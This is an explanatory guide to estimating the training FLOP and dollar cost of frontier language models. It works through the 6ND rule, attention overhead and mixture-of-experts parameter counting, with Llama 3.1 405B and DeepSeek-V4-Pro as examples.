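# How to estimate the training compute and dollar cost of a frontier AI model

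## What is being estimated and which figures it starts from

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train an AI model. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, keeps thousands of specialized chips busy for weeks or months, and those chips are expensive to buy or rent. Developers rarely publish what they spend, but outsiders can estimate it because the amount of arithmetic depends mainly on the size of the model and the quantity of text it learned from, and the speed and rental price of the chips are more or less public. The calculation is simple, and most of the work is finding the inputs and deciding how far to trust them.

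### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its parameters (N) are the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The token count (D) includes repeats, so a book used twice in training counts twice.

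Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The parameters used for any one token are called active parameters, and their number is much smaller than the total. The amount of arithmetic depends on the number of active parameters.

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A common approximation is that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token. Most of the arithmetic in a model is multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum. *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind Epoch AI's database of AI models, counts each multiply-and-add as two FLOP, to match how chip makers usually state performance. Counting the pair as one operation halves the figure.

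FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures a speed, much as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. Writers often confuse the two because the plural "FLOPs" looks like an abbreviation for the speed. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, uses "FLOPs" for the operations needed for a single token and, a few lines later, for a chip's top speed.

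The chips are accelerators, processors that carry out huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, but Google has its own TPUs and the Chinese company Huawei sells the Ascend line. Every accelerator has a peak rate, the maximum FLOP/s its maker states for a given number format. The format matters because a chip can usually process 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones. Nvidia's H800 has a peak rate of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit formats, or nearly a quadrillion operations per second. No real training run sustains this rate. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of the peak rate that goes into the operations the model's mathematics requires. A GPU-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour, and the term also covers TPUs and Ascend chips.

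Training has two stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict general text. Post-training, the second stage, covers fine-tuning on chosen examples, reinforcement learning (in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones), and distillation (in which one model learns to imitate another). Both stages use compute, but developers describe pretraining in far more quantitative detail.

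### From operations to dollars

One formula links all these quantities:

$$\text{dollars} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak rate} \times \text{utilization} \times 3{,}600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

The peak rate times the utilization is the number of useful operations a chip completes per second. Multiplying by 3,600 converts this to operations per hour, so the whole fraction is a number of GPU-hours, which the price converts to dollars. Denain and Wu (2026) used this equation in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to price the models of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

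A hypothetical training run uses 10²⁴ FLOP on chips with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, each chip completes 1.44 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, so the run needs about 694,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs about $1.4 million. An error in any one input changes the estimated cost by the same factor, so the cost would double if the true utilization were 20%, if the chips had half the peak rate, or if the rental price were $4.

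The first half of the chain can also be run in reverse, to estimate compute from chip time. OpenAI wrote that training iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI multiplied the 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, the V100's peak rate of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 30%, and got 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

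When both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design and data, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilization. That preference makes sense for estimating FLOP, but a published GPU-hour figure, if there is one, is a better starting point for estimating dollar cost, because it can be multiplied by a price per GPU-hour without guessing utilization.

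### What developers publish

Chip makers publish peak rates, and cloud companies advertise rental prices. The other figures have to come from the developer, and how much developers disclose differs a great deal between open-weight and closed models.

The developer of an open-weight model releases its parameters as files that anyone can download, so outsiders can count them directly. The accompanying configuration file gives the number of layers and their dimensions. The files do not show how many tokens the model was trained on, so an estimator depends on the developer's technical report, which often includes the figure. It is harder to find out which chips the developer used, how many, for how long, and at what price, because a company may release a model but keep details of its business and supply chain private.

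Developers usually don't disclose even the parameter count of a closed model, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the annual AI Index, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems. It also found that training compute has kept rising, which it could establish only because outsiders can estimate compute independently.

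*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, also found that companies were most opaque about training data and training compute, among other subjects. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but that drop probably overstates the change in companies' behavior. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the 2025 edition also set stricter criteria for several indicators and scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek.

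### Who needs the estimates

Regulators need the FLOP count because some rules attach duties to any model whose training compute exceeds a threshold. They don't need to estimate the dollar cost, since neither the price of a GPU-hour nor the efficiency of the developer's cluster affects whether a model falls under such a rule.

A budget planner inside a company runs the chain forwards, before training starts. The planner chooses the numbers of parameters and tokens, knows which chips are available, and needs to work out how many GPU-hours to reserve and what they will cost. This is the easiest case because the planner can measure utilization on a short trial run.

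Analysts of competition instead ask what a rival who already has the recipe would have to pay to train the same model again. Denain and Wu argue that if most of a developer's spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what works could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The relevant price is what the rival would pay using the chips it can get, which may differ a good deal from what the original developer paid.

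### Three meanings of "what did it cost?"

Much of the disagreement about training costs comes from people answering different questions.

The narrowest estimate covers only the final training run, meaning the pretraining and post-training that produced the released model. It excludes experiments and abandoned runs. The chain formula gives this estimate, which is the right one for the rival with the recipe.

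A second question is what it would cost to buy the whole cluster outright. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek trained V3, its earlier model, on 2,048 H800s. The cluster's acquisition cost is the purchase price of those chips and the servers and networking around them. An investor can use it to see how much capital a company needed before it could begin. It overstates the cost of one model, because the company can train the next model on the same chips. Only the amortized cost of the chips, the part of their value that the run uses up, counts toward that run.

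The broadest estimate covers the whole research programme, including small-scale experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never released. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024 at around $5 billion, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. An estimate for the programme and one for the final runs could therefore differ tenfold and both be right. The $5 billion excludes salaries. The broadest estimate also includes failed training runs. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025. An estimate of the final run would not include the cost of that failure.

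The distinction matters particularly for DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models shook markets by reaching frontier-level performance on a "relatively tiny budget", according to Fortune (2026). A developer can report a small figure for a final run and still have a large cluster and a large research programme.

### The published figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a good model to try the method on. DeepSeek published its parameter and token counts, which many developers of comparable models withhold, but left out most of the hardware details an estimator would want. The model was also close to the frontier when it was released, trailing the leading models by about three to six months by DeepSeek's own estimate.

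The preview version came out on April 24, 2026, with a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Hugging Face, *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The figures below come from *DeepSeek-V4*, except for the number formats, which come from DeepSeek's model card, the short public description that accompanies the files.

| Quantity | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026 preview) |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 49 billion |
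| Pretraining tokens | 33 trillion |
| Layers | 61 |
| Hidden dimension (width of each layer) | 7,168 |
| Expert sub-networks per layer | 384, of which each token uses 6, plus 1 that every token uses |
| Length of training sequences | 4,000 tokens at first, then 16,000, 64,000 and 1 million |
| Largest batch | 94.4 million tokens |
| Number format, base model | mostly 8-bit |
| Number format, finished model | 4-bit for the experts, mostly 8-bit elsewhere |

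The estimate uses 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro. This figure comes from the body of the technical report, which gives 32 trillion for V4-Flash. The model card and the report's summary give only "more than 32T" for each model.

In post-training, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, using fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It then distilled more than ten of these teacher models into a single student. Its description of this pipeline gives no total for the tokens that the specialists or the student processed.

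The report's sections on infrastructure and pretraining also do not identify the chips that trained V4-Pro, their number, the GPU-hours or the cost. They mention an "existing FP8 training framework", which suggests that much of the training arithmetic used this 8-bit number format. They also describe tests of one piece of software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but that does not establish which chips trained the model.

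Press accounts conflict on which chips trained DeepSeek's V4. Fortune reported that DeepSeek said it had trained the new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Tom's Hardware also reported that V4 was trained on Ascend. Reuters' *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026) reports only that Huawei said its chips did some of the training, and adds that DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips. Another version of the Reuters story, by Baptista, narrows Huawei's statement to part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model. Huawei had a strong incentive to claim as much credit as it could, so its silence about Pro is some evidence that Pro wasn't trained on its chips. However, the 36Kr reporting in ChinaTalk attributes V4's late arrival partly to moving DeepSeek's training framework from Nvidia to Ascend. Most of Pro's training was probably done on Nvidia chips, but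 DeepSeek has not confirmed this.

All these figures belong to the April preview, which DeepSeek has since replaced with an official release, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. According to the company's description in Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, the release has the same basic structure and scores much higher on agent tasks, but the description does not give the amount of extra training behind the improvement. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports the September launch of a newer model, a 552-billion-parameter successor to the Flash line.

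## Counting the operations needed to pretrain a dense model

The chain from operations to dollars starts with a FLOP count, and the simplest case is a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token. The standard estimate for such a model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where C is the pretraining compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.

The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study of how language models improve with size, data and compute. The study required a quick way to estimate the compute of many training runs. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared the rule with a fuller count and found only small differences. It is still the usual method. For example, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies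 it to open models including Qwen3-8B. With 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, that model's estimate is 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Where the six comes from

Nearly all of a language model's parameters are weights in matrices. For each token, a layer receives a list of numbers and multiplies it by a matrix to get a new list, which it passes on.

Consider a tiny matrix that turns three numbers into two. It has six weights. Each output is a sum of three products, so every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes 12 FLOP, or two per weight. (Strictly, the first product in each sum needs no addition, but in a matrix thousands of numbers wide this makes no difference.)

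This calculation, repeated through all the layers, is the forward pass, and it ends in a prediction of the next token. The training algorithm then measures how wrong the prediction was, which gives a number called the loss. To reduce the loss, the algorithm needs gradients, which tell it how much the loss would change if a given number changed slightly. It finds them by working back through the layers in reverse order, in the backward pass, and at each matrix it has two jobs:

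- It computes the gradient of the weights. For each weight, it multiplies the input that the weight acted on by the gradient of the output that the weight fed, and adds the product to a running total. With six weights this takes another 12 FLOP.
- It computes the gradient of the inputs. These inputs were the outputs of the layer before, so the algorithm can't go further back without knowing how the loss depends on them. Each of the three inputs affected two outputs, which again means six multiplications and six additions, or 12 FLOP.

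The total is 36 FLOP for six weights. The same reasoning holds for a matrix of any size. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online guide to training large models, gives the general form for n tokens and a matrix with P rows and M columns:

$$\underbrace{2nPM}_{\text{forward}} + \underbrace{2nPM}_{\text{gradient of weights}} + \underbrace{2nPM}_{\text{gradient of inputs}} = 6nPM$$

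A P-by-M matrix has P times M weights, so adding up all the matrices gives six FLOP per parameter per token for training. Generating text with a finished model needs only the forward pass, which takes two FLOP per parameter per token.

A model also has parameters outside its matrices, such as the scaling factors that keep numbers within a reasonable range between layers. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) found that these added less than 0.1% to the parameter count in each of 16 models, so an estimator can ignore them.

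### Measuring the backward pass

The derivation implies that the backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In an Epoch AI study, Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla calculated this ratio for different kinds of network, then measured it with a profiler, a program that records the operations other software carries out. They concluded that the ratio is typically close to 2:1 but can range from 1:1 to 3:1.

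The low end comes from a network's first layer. There is no earlier layer to pass a gradient to, so the algorithm can skip computing the gradient of the inputs. One test network had 150,528 inputs feeding a first layer of 4,096 units, so nearly all of its weights were in that layer. Its ratio approached 1:1 as the batch (the number of examples processed before each weight update) grew.

The high end comes from the weight update. The algorithm adjusts every weight once per batch, which takes two FLOP per weight with the simplest method. If a batch contains only one example, the update takes as many FLOP as the forward pass, and the ratio rises to 3:1. Hobbhahn and Sevilla observed this in a network with a single input, and the ratio fell towards 2:1 with larger batches.

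Neither extreme applies to a large language model. The first matrix in a language model comes after a table of trainable parameters, so the algorithm also needs the gradient of that matrix's inputs. The weight update is negligible. Adam, a widely used update method, takes about 18 FLOP per parameter by Epoch AI's count. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with batches of 16 million tokens for most of the run. At that batch size, the forward and backward passes took about 96 million FLOP per parameter for each update, and the update itself added roughly one part in five million to that.

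The profiler missed some operations and counted others twice. Hobbhahn and Sevilla corrected for this as far as they could but did not rule out a mistake. Their tests used small artificial networks and image-recognition networks, not language models. The 2:1 ratio is still among the safest numbers in the estimate, because the measured extremes occurred where the theory predicted, and the theory only involves counting multiplications.

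### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, suits a worked example because it is dense and Meta published its parameter count, its token count and its training compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.79 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

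and Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵.

This agreement is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks, because Meta may have used the same rule to get its figure. Many published FLOP counts are calculated as 6ND. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), for example, lists Google's LaMDA with 137 billion parameters, 674 billion tokens and 5.54 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches 6ND to three digits. Meta also extrapolated from smaller models that the best use of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, but the rule gives 3.99 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that pair, 5% over the budget. The second digit of any of these figures is too uncertain to rely on.

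A better test is to add up every operation in the model. Hoffmann and colleagues did this for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. Their totals ranged from 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND, with the largest gap at 305 million parameters. Careful counts of the same model can differ by about as much. Hoffmann and colleagues got 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, while the original Gopher paper reported 5.76 × 10²³.

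The token count for Llama is also slightly uncertain. Meta describes a standard stage on 15.6 trillion tokens, followed by a stage on about 800 billion tokens that taught the model to handle much longer texts. Elsewhere the paper gives 15.6 trillion as the total for pretraining, so it is unclear whether the 800 billion are included. If they are extra, they add 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5%.

### The attention term

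The largest computation that 6ND leaves out is part of attention, which lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes the current one. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key to get a score, then adds up the earlier tokens' values, weighted by those scores.

The matrices that produce the queries, keys and values consist of parameters, so 6ND covers them. The comparison and the weighted sum use no parameters, because in both steps the model multiplies numbers it has just computed from the text. The number of operations in these steps therefore depends on the length of the text and not on N.

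Let S be the context length (the number of tokens in one training sequence), d the attention width (the combined length of a token's queries in one layer) and L the number of layers. Comparing one query with one key takes 2d FLOP, and adding one weighted value takes another 2d. If a token attends to all S tokens in the sequence, the forward pass takes 4Sd FLOP per layer. The backward pass again takes twice as much, so the total is 12Sd per layer, or 12LSd per token for the whole model.

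Most language models use causal attention, meaning that a token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. A token near the start of the sequence has few others to attend to and a token near the end has nearly all of them, so the average is about half of S. This halves the cost:

$$\text{attention FLOP per token} \approx 6LSd$$

*CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for writing code, derives the same expression.

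Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. At a context length of 8,192 tokens, which Meta used for most of the training, attention takes 6 × 126 × 8,192 × 16,384 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The parameters take 6 × 405 billion ≈ 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP per token, so attention adds about 4%. At 131,072 tokens, the longest context Meta trained on, attention adds 67%. The table gives the results of the same formula for all three sizes of Llama 3.1.

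| Model | Layers | Width | Added by attention at 8,192 tokens | Added by attention at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 13% | 215% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 8% | 123% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 4% | 67% |

The percentage is smaller for larger models because the parameter count grows with the square of the width, while the attention term grows only in proportion to it. A layer in a standard dense model has about 12d² weights, which makes N about 12Ld². Dividing the attention term by 6N then gives a simple ratio:

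$$\frac{6LSd}{6 \times 12Ld^2} = \frac{S}{12d}$$

If the context length is no greater than the model's width, attention adds at most about 8% to the operation count, and an estimator can usually ignore it. Attention takes as many operations as the rest of the model when the context is 12 times the width, which for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 197,000 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that attention is a relatively small part of the total when the width is greater than one-twelfth of the context length, but at that width attention is still half the total. They were reasonable to leave it out because most of their models were far wider than that.

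Leaving out attention matters for small models even at ordinary context lengths. Porian and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 902 million parameters on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and attention added 10% to 21% to the FLOP count. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on building training software with AI, replaced 6ND with an exact count for this reason. In its 0.5-billion-parameter model, attention made up 18.8% of all FLOP at 4,096 tokens.

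Long contexts take so much compute that developers usually save them for the end of training. Meta trained on short sequences first because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. It then raised the context length in six steps over roughly the last 800 billion tokens, which limits the effect on the total. Attention at 8,192 tokens adds about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the 15.6 trillion tokens. Even if Meta had used the full 131,072 tokens for all of the last 800 billion, attention in that stage would have taken only 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding both to the 6ND figure, along with the 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the tokens that may or may not be extra, gives about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 6ND estimate is therefore at most about 11% too low for this model. The true gap is probably smaller, since Meta also blocked attention between unrelated documents in the same sequence, which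 reduces the number of comparisons.

Halving the attention term is correct for a model that predicts the next token, because half of the comparisons between tokens contribute nothing to the result. Not all published formulas do this. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compared several and found that the counts in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper and in Narayanan and colleagues' *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) match a model whose tokens attend in both directions. The formula in *How To Scale Your Model* is not halved either. Without halving, attention would add 8% to the operation count for Llama 3.1 405B at a context length of 8,192 tokens and 134% at 131,072. The full term is correct for models whose tokens attend in both directions, such as the diffusion language models in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion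 and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), which fill in missing words across a whole passage.

### Which parameters to count

Two of a language model's matrices have one row for each token in its fixed vocabulary. The embedding table, at the start, turns each token into a list of numbers. The output layer, at the end, turns the final list of numbers into a score for every token that could come next. Even when the two matrices are the same size, looking up a row in the embedding table takes no arithmetic, while the output layer is a matrix multiplication that takes the full six FLOP per parameter.

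The best value of N therefore includes the output layer but not the embedding table. Some models use one matrix for both, and it should count once. Published parameter counts usually include the embedding table, but the difference is trivial for a large model. Llama 3.1 405B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so its embedding table has 128,000 × 16,384 ≈ 2.1 billion parameters, or half a percent of the total. In Llama 3.1 8B, the table makes up about 6.5%.

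The error can be much larger in older or smaller models. Google's original Transformer, from 2017, had 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in total. For this model, 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Nearly all of the difference comes from two embedding tables, which together have about 62 million parameters. Excluding those parameters, 6ND gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸.

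Leaving out too many parameters is also a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the vocabulary matrices from N, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted all parameters (Pearce and Song, 2024, *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*). In the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained, the output layer held 93.5% of the parameters that do arithmetic, so excluding it would have removed almost all of the FLOP count. They found that the decision to count or exclude this layer was one of the main reasons the two earlier papers disagreed about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text.

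For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters.

### Which tokens to count

D includes repeats, so it equals the size of the dataset only if the model went through the data exactly once. If a developer reports only the dataset's size, an estimator has to multiply it by the number of epochs (full passes through the dataset) to get D. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses separate symbols for the two quantities to avoid confusion.

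The opposite error is to multiply by the number of epochs when the token total already includes repeats. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens from six sources. That total already includes 3.4 passes through Wikipedia and only 13% of the GitHub code, so D is 1.4 trillion with no adjustment. A report's wording usually shows which figure it gives. "Trained on 15.6 trillion tokens" normally means tokens processed, while "a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens", which also appears in Meta's paper, describes the data. The two figures differ by only 4% for Llama, but for a model trained for four epochs, using the dataset size would make the estimate a quarter of the correct value.

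### Which operations to count

A multiply-and-add is conventionally counted as two operations, but chips usually carry out the pair as a single instruction, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some profilers therefore count it as one. Someone who divides such a count by a chip's peak rate, which is usually calculated by counting the pair as two, will get half the true number of GPU-hours and half the cost. If a published figure for a dense model with a short context is close to 3ND, the developer probably counted each pair once.

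The count also excludes operations that training software repeats to save memory. The software often discards intermediate results during the forward pass and recomputes them later, which affects GPU-hours but not the number of operations the model mathematically requires.

The number format does not change the count, because multiplying two 8-bit numbers is one operation, just like multiplying two 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI does not adjust for format in its database. DeepSeek appears to have used 8-bit arithmetic for much of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training, which may have reduced the GPU-hours but not the FLOP count.

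## Counting operations for mixture-of-experts models

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 49 billion of them per token, so N in the 6ND rule is 49 billion.

### How routing works

Each layer of a language model has two parts: attention, which draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts. A small matrix, the router, gives every expert a score for the current token. The layer then runs the token through the K experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores:

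$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } K} p_i \, E_i(x)$$

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, E_i is expert i and p_i is its score.

V4-Pro has 384 of these routed experts in each layer and uses six per token. Each layer also has one shared expert that processes every token. In the first three layers, a fixed formula based on the token's identity, rather than the scores, determines which six experts are used, but this doesn't change the FLOP count.

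If the layer doesn't send a token to an expert, that expert's weights aren't used in the token's forward or backward pass. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from Nvidia, therefore estimates training compute at roughly six FLOP per active parameter per token. The idle experts still take up memory, so the total parameter count affects how many chips a developer needs, but it has almost no effect on the number of operations.

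### The error from using total parameters

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion. For V4-Pro, the rule gives

$$6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

The table shows what happens if an estimator uses the total parameter count by mistake.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP from active parameters | FLOP from total parameters | Overestimate |
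|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 18 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 33 times |

An error this large can reverse comparisons between models. V4-Pro took about a quarter of the compute that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, but the wrong count would put it at eight times Llama's compute.

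The token count matters much less here. Using 32 trillion tokens, the minimum on DeepSeek's model card, instead of 33 trillion would lower the result by 3%, to 9.4 × 10²⁴.

### Counting active parameters from a configuration file

Developers of open-weight models usually state the active parameter count. An estimator can use the model's configuration file to check the count, or to calculate it if it is missing. A user's copy of V4-Pro's configuration file on Hugging Face matches DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4*, on hidden size, layer count and expert counts. The file also gives an expert width of 3,072 and a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens.

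The experts are the easiest part to count. Each has three matrices that connect the hidden size to the expert width, which makes 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 ≈ 66.1 million parameters. A token uses seven experts per layer, so the 61 layers contribute

$$61 \times 7 \times 66.1 \text{ million} \approx 28.2 \text{ billion}$$

The file's "experts per token" entry counts only the routed experts. Omitting the shared expert would undercount the active parameters by 4 billion, or 8% of the total active.

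DeepSeek's report gives the work for one token in one expert as 6hd FLOP, where h is the hidden size and d is the expert width. The 6 comes from three matrices at two FLOP per weight and covers only the forward pass, unlike the 6 in 6ND, which also covers the backward pass. Training therefore takes 18hd FLOP.

Attention varies more from model to model, and V4-Pro's is unusual. It has 128 heads, which are parallel copies of the attention computation, and each works with lists of 512 numbers. Each layer contains these matrices:

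- For the queries, one matrix shrinks the token from 7,168 numbers to 1,536, and another expands the result to 128 × 512 = 65,536. Together they have 111.7 million parameters.
- For the keys and values, a single matrix turns 7,168 numbers into 512. According to Nvidia's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.layers*, which documents the layout of DeepSeek's code, the same 512 numbers serve as both key and value. Further matrices compress these lists across neighbouring tokens. The total is 11.0 million parameters in 31 of the layers and 18.4 million in the other 30.
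- Those 30 layers also have an indexer, which picks the parts of the text worth attending to. It has 16.7 million parameters.
- For the output, the model divides the heads into 16 groups, shrinks each group's 4,096 numbers to 1,024, and turns the combined 16,384 numbers back into 7,168. These matrices have 184.5 million parameters.

Attention therefore has 307 million parameters in each of the 31 layers and 331 million in each of the other 30, for a total of 19.5 billion. Assuming the textbook design of four 7,168 by 7,168 matrices per layer would give only 12.5 billion.

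| Component | Active parameters (billions) | Total parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 28.21 | 1,551.43 |
| Attention | 19.46 | 19.46 |
| Routers and connections between layers | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Output layer | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Embedding table | 0 | 0.93 |
| Sum | 48.85 | 1,573.00 |

Both sums round to the sizes DeepSeek states, 49 billion and 1.6 trillion. Including the embedding table, which takes no arithmetic, would raise the active count to 49.8 billion.

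Other models need small changes to the method. V3's first three layers have ordinary dense feed-forward networks, which an estimator has to count separately. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super and Ultra shrink each token's vector before sending it to the routed experts, so those experts are smaller than the hidden size suggests, but the shared experts still use the full hidden size.

### Smaller items the simple count misses

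The router is too small to matter. In V4-Pro it has 7,168 × 384 ≈ 2.8 million parameters per layer, or 0.17 billion across all layers, which is about 0.3% of the active parameters. Some published active counts may leave the router out.

Uneven routing can change the count in either direction. Some developers cap the number of tokens an expert can accept from each batch. Extra tokens skip that expert, which avoids the computation it would have done on them. Routed experts hold about half of V4-Pro's active parameters, so dropping 1% of the assignments would lower the FLOP count by about 0.5%. DeepSeek describes several ways of balancing the load between V4's experts but no such cap.

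Padding increases the number of operations the chip performs. Software often fills an expert's batch with zeros to reach a convenient size. Nvidia's 4-bit training code, for example, rounds each expert's token count up to a multiple of 128. The chip multiplies these zeros like any other numbers, but the model's mathematics doesn't require it, so padding counts as lower hardware utilization rather than as extra FLOPs.

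A larger omission is the extra prediction head, a block in both V3 and V4-Pro that learns to predict one token further ahead. In V4-Pro, it adds one more layer and a second use of the output layer, equivalent to about 1.7 billion more active parameters, or 3% to 4%. Headline sizes often exclude this block. V3 is reported as having 671 billion parameters without it and 685 billion with it.

The weight update is the one step where compute depends on total parameters, because the optimizer adjusts every expert after each batch. With Adam, the update's compute would be negligible. But DeepSeek used a newer method called Muon for most of V4's weights, and Muon runs ten rounds of matrix multiplication on each weight matrix. For an expert matrix of 3,072 by 7,168, this takes roughly 150,000 FLOP per parameter. One update across all the experts takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, compared with 2.8 × 10¹⁹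 for the forward and backward passes on V4-Pro's largest batch. The update therefore adds slightly under 1%, and somewhat more early in training, when the batches were smaller.

DeepSeek also had trouble with unstable training. When the training loss jumped, its software returned to a slightly earlier point in training and then ran for a while in a mode that chose the experts in advance. This mode required an extra forward pass over the data, which made training about 20% slower while it was active. DeepSeek calls the overall overhead negligible but does not say how many tokens were repeated.

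### Why the standard attention term is far too high

The standard attention term, 6LSd FLOP per token for L layers, context length S and attention width d, applies when each token attends to every earlier one. V4-Pro's layers avoid most of that computation. According to Hugging Face's article *DeepSeek-V4*, the first two layers use Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA), and the remaining 59 alternate between Compressed Sparse Attention and HCA.

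Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry, and the current token attends to all the entries. Compressed Sparse Attention merges only four tokens at a time, which leaves far more entries. The indexer scores them, and the token attends to the 1,024 with the highest scores. In both kinds of layer, the token also attends to the latest 128 tokens in uncompressed form.

Consider a sequence of 65,536 tokens. On average, a token has about 32,768 others before it. In a Heavily Compressed Attention layer it attends to an average of 256 merged entries and 128 recent tokens, or 384 items. In a Compressed Sparse Attention layer it attends to about 1,120. Each item takes 12 FLOP per unit of attention width in training, so the cost per token is

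$$12 \times 65{,}536 \times (31 \times 384 + 30 \times 1{,}120) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{10} \text{ FLOP}$$

The indexer still has to score every merged entry, an average of 8,192 per token, but each score takes only one-sixteenth as much arithmetic as attending to the entry. This adds 1.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, for a total of 4.8 × 10¹⁰. The standard term gives 1.6 × 10¹², which is 33 times as much.

The table compares the two counts at each of V4-Pro's training lengths, as a percentage of the FLOP that come from the parameters.

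| Sequence length | Added by the standard term | Added by V4-Pro's design |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 33% | 6% |
| 16,384 | 134% | 19% |
| 65,536 | 535% | 16% |
| 1,048,576 | about 8,600% | 110% |

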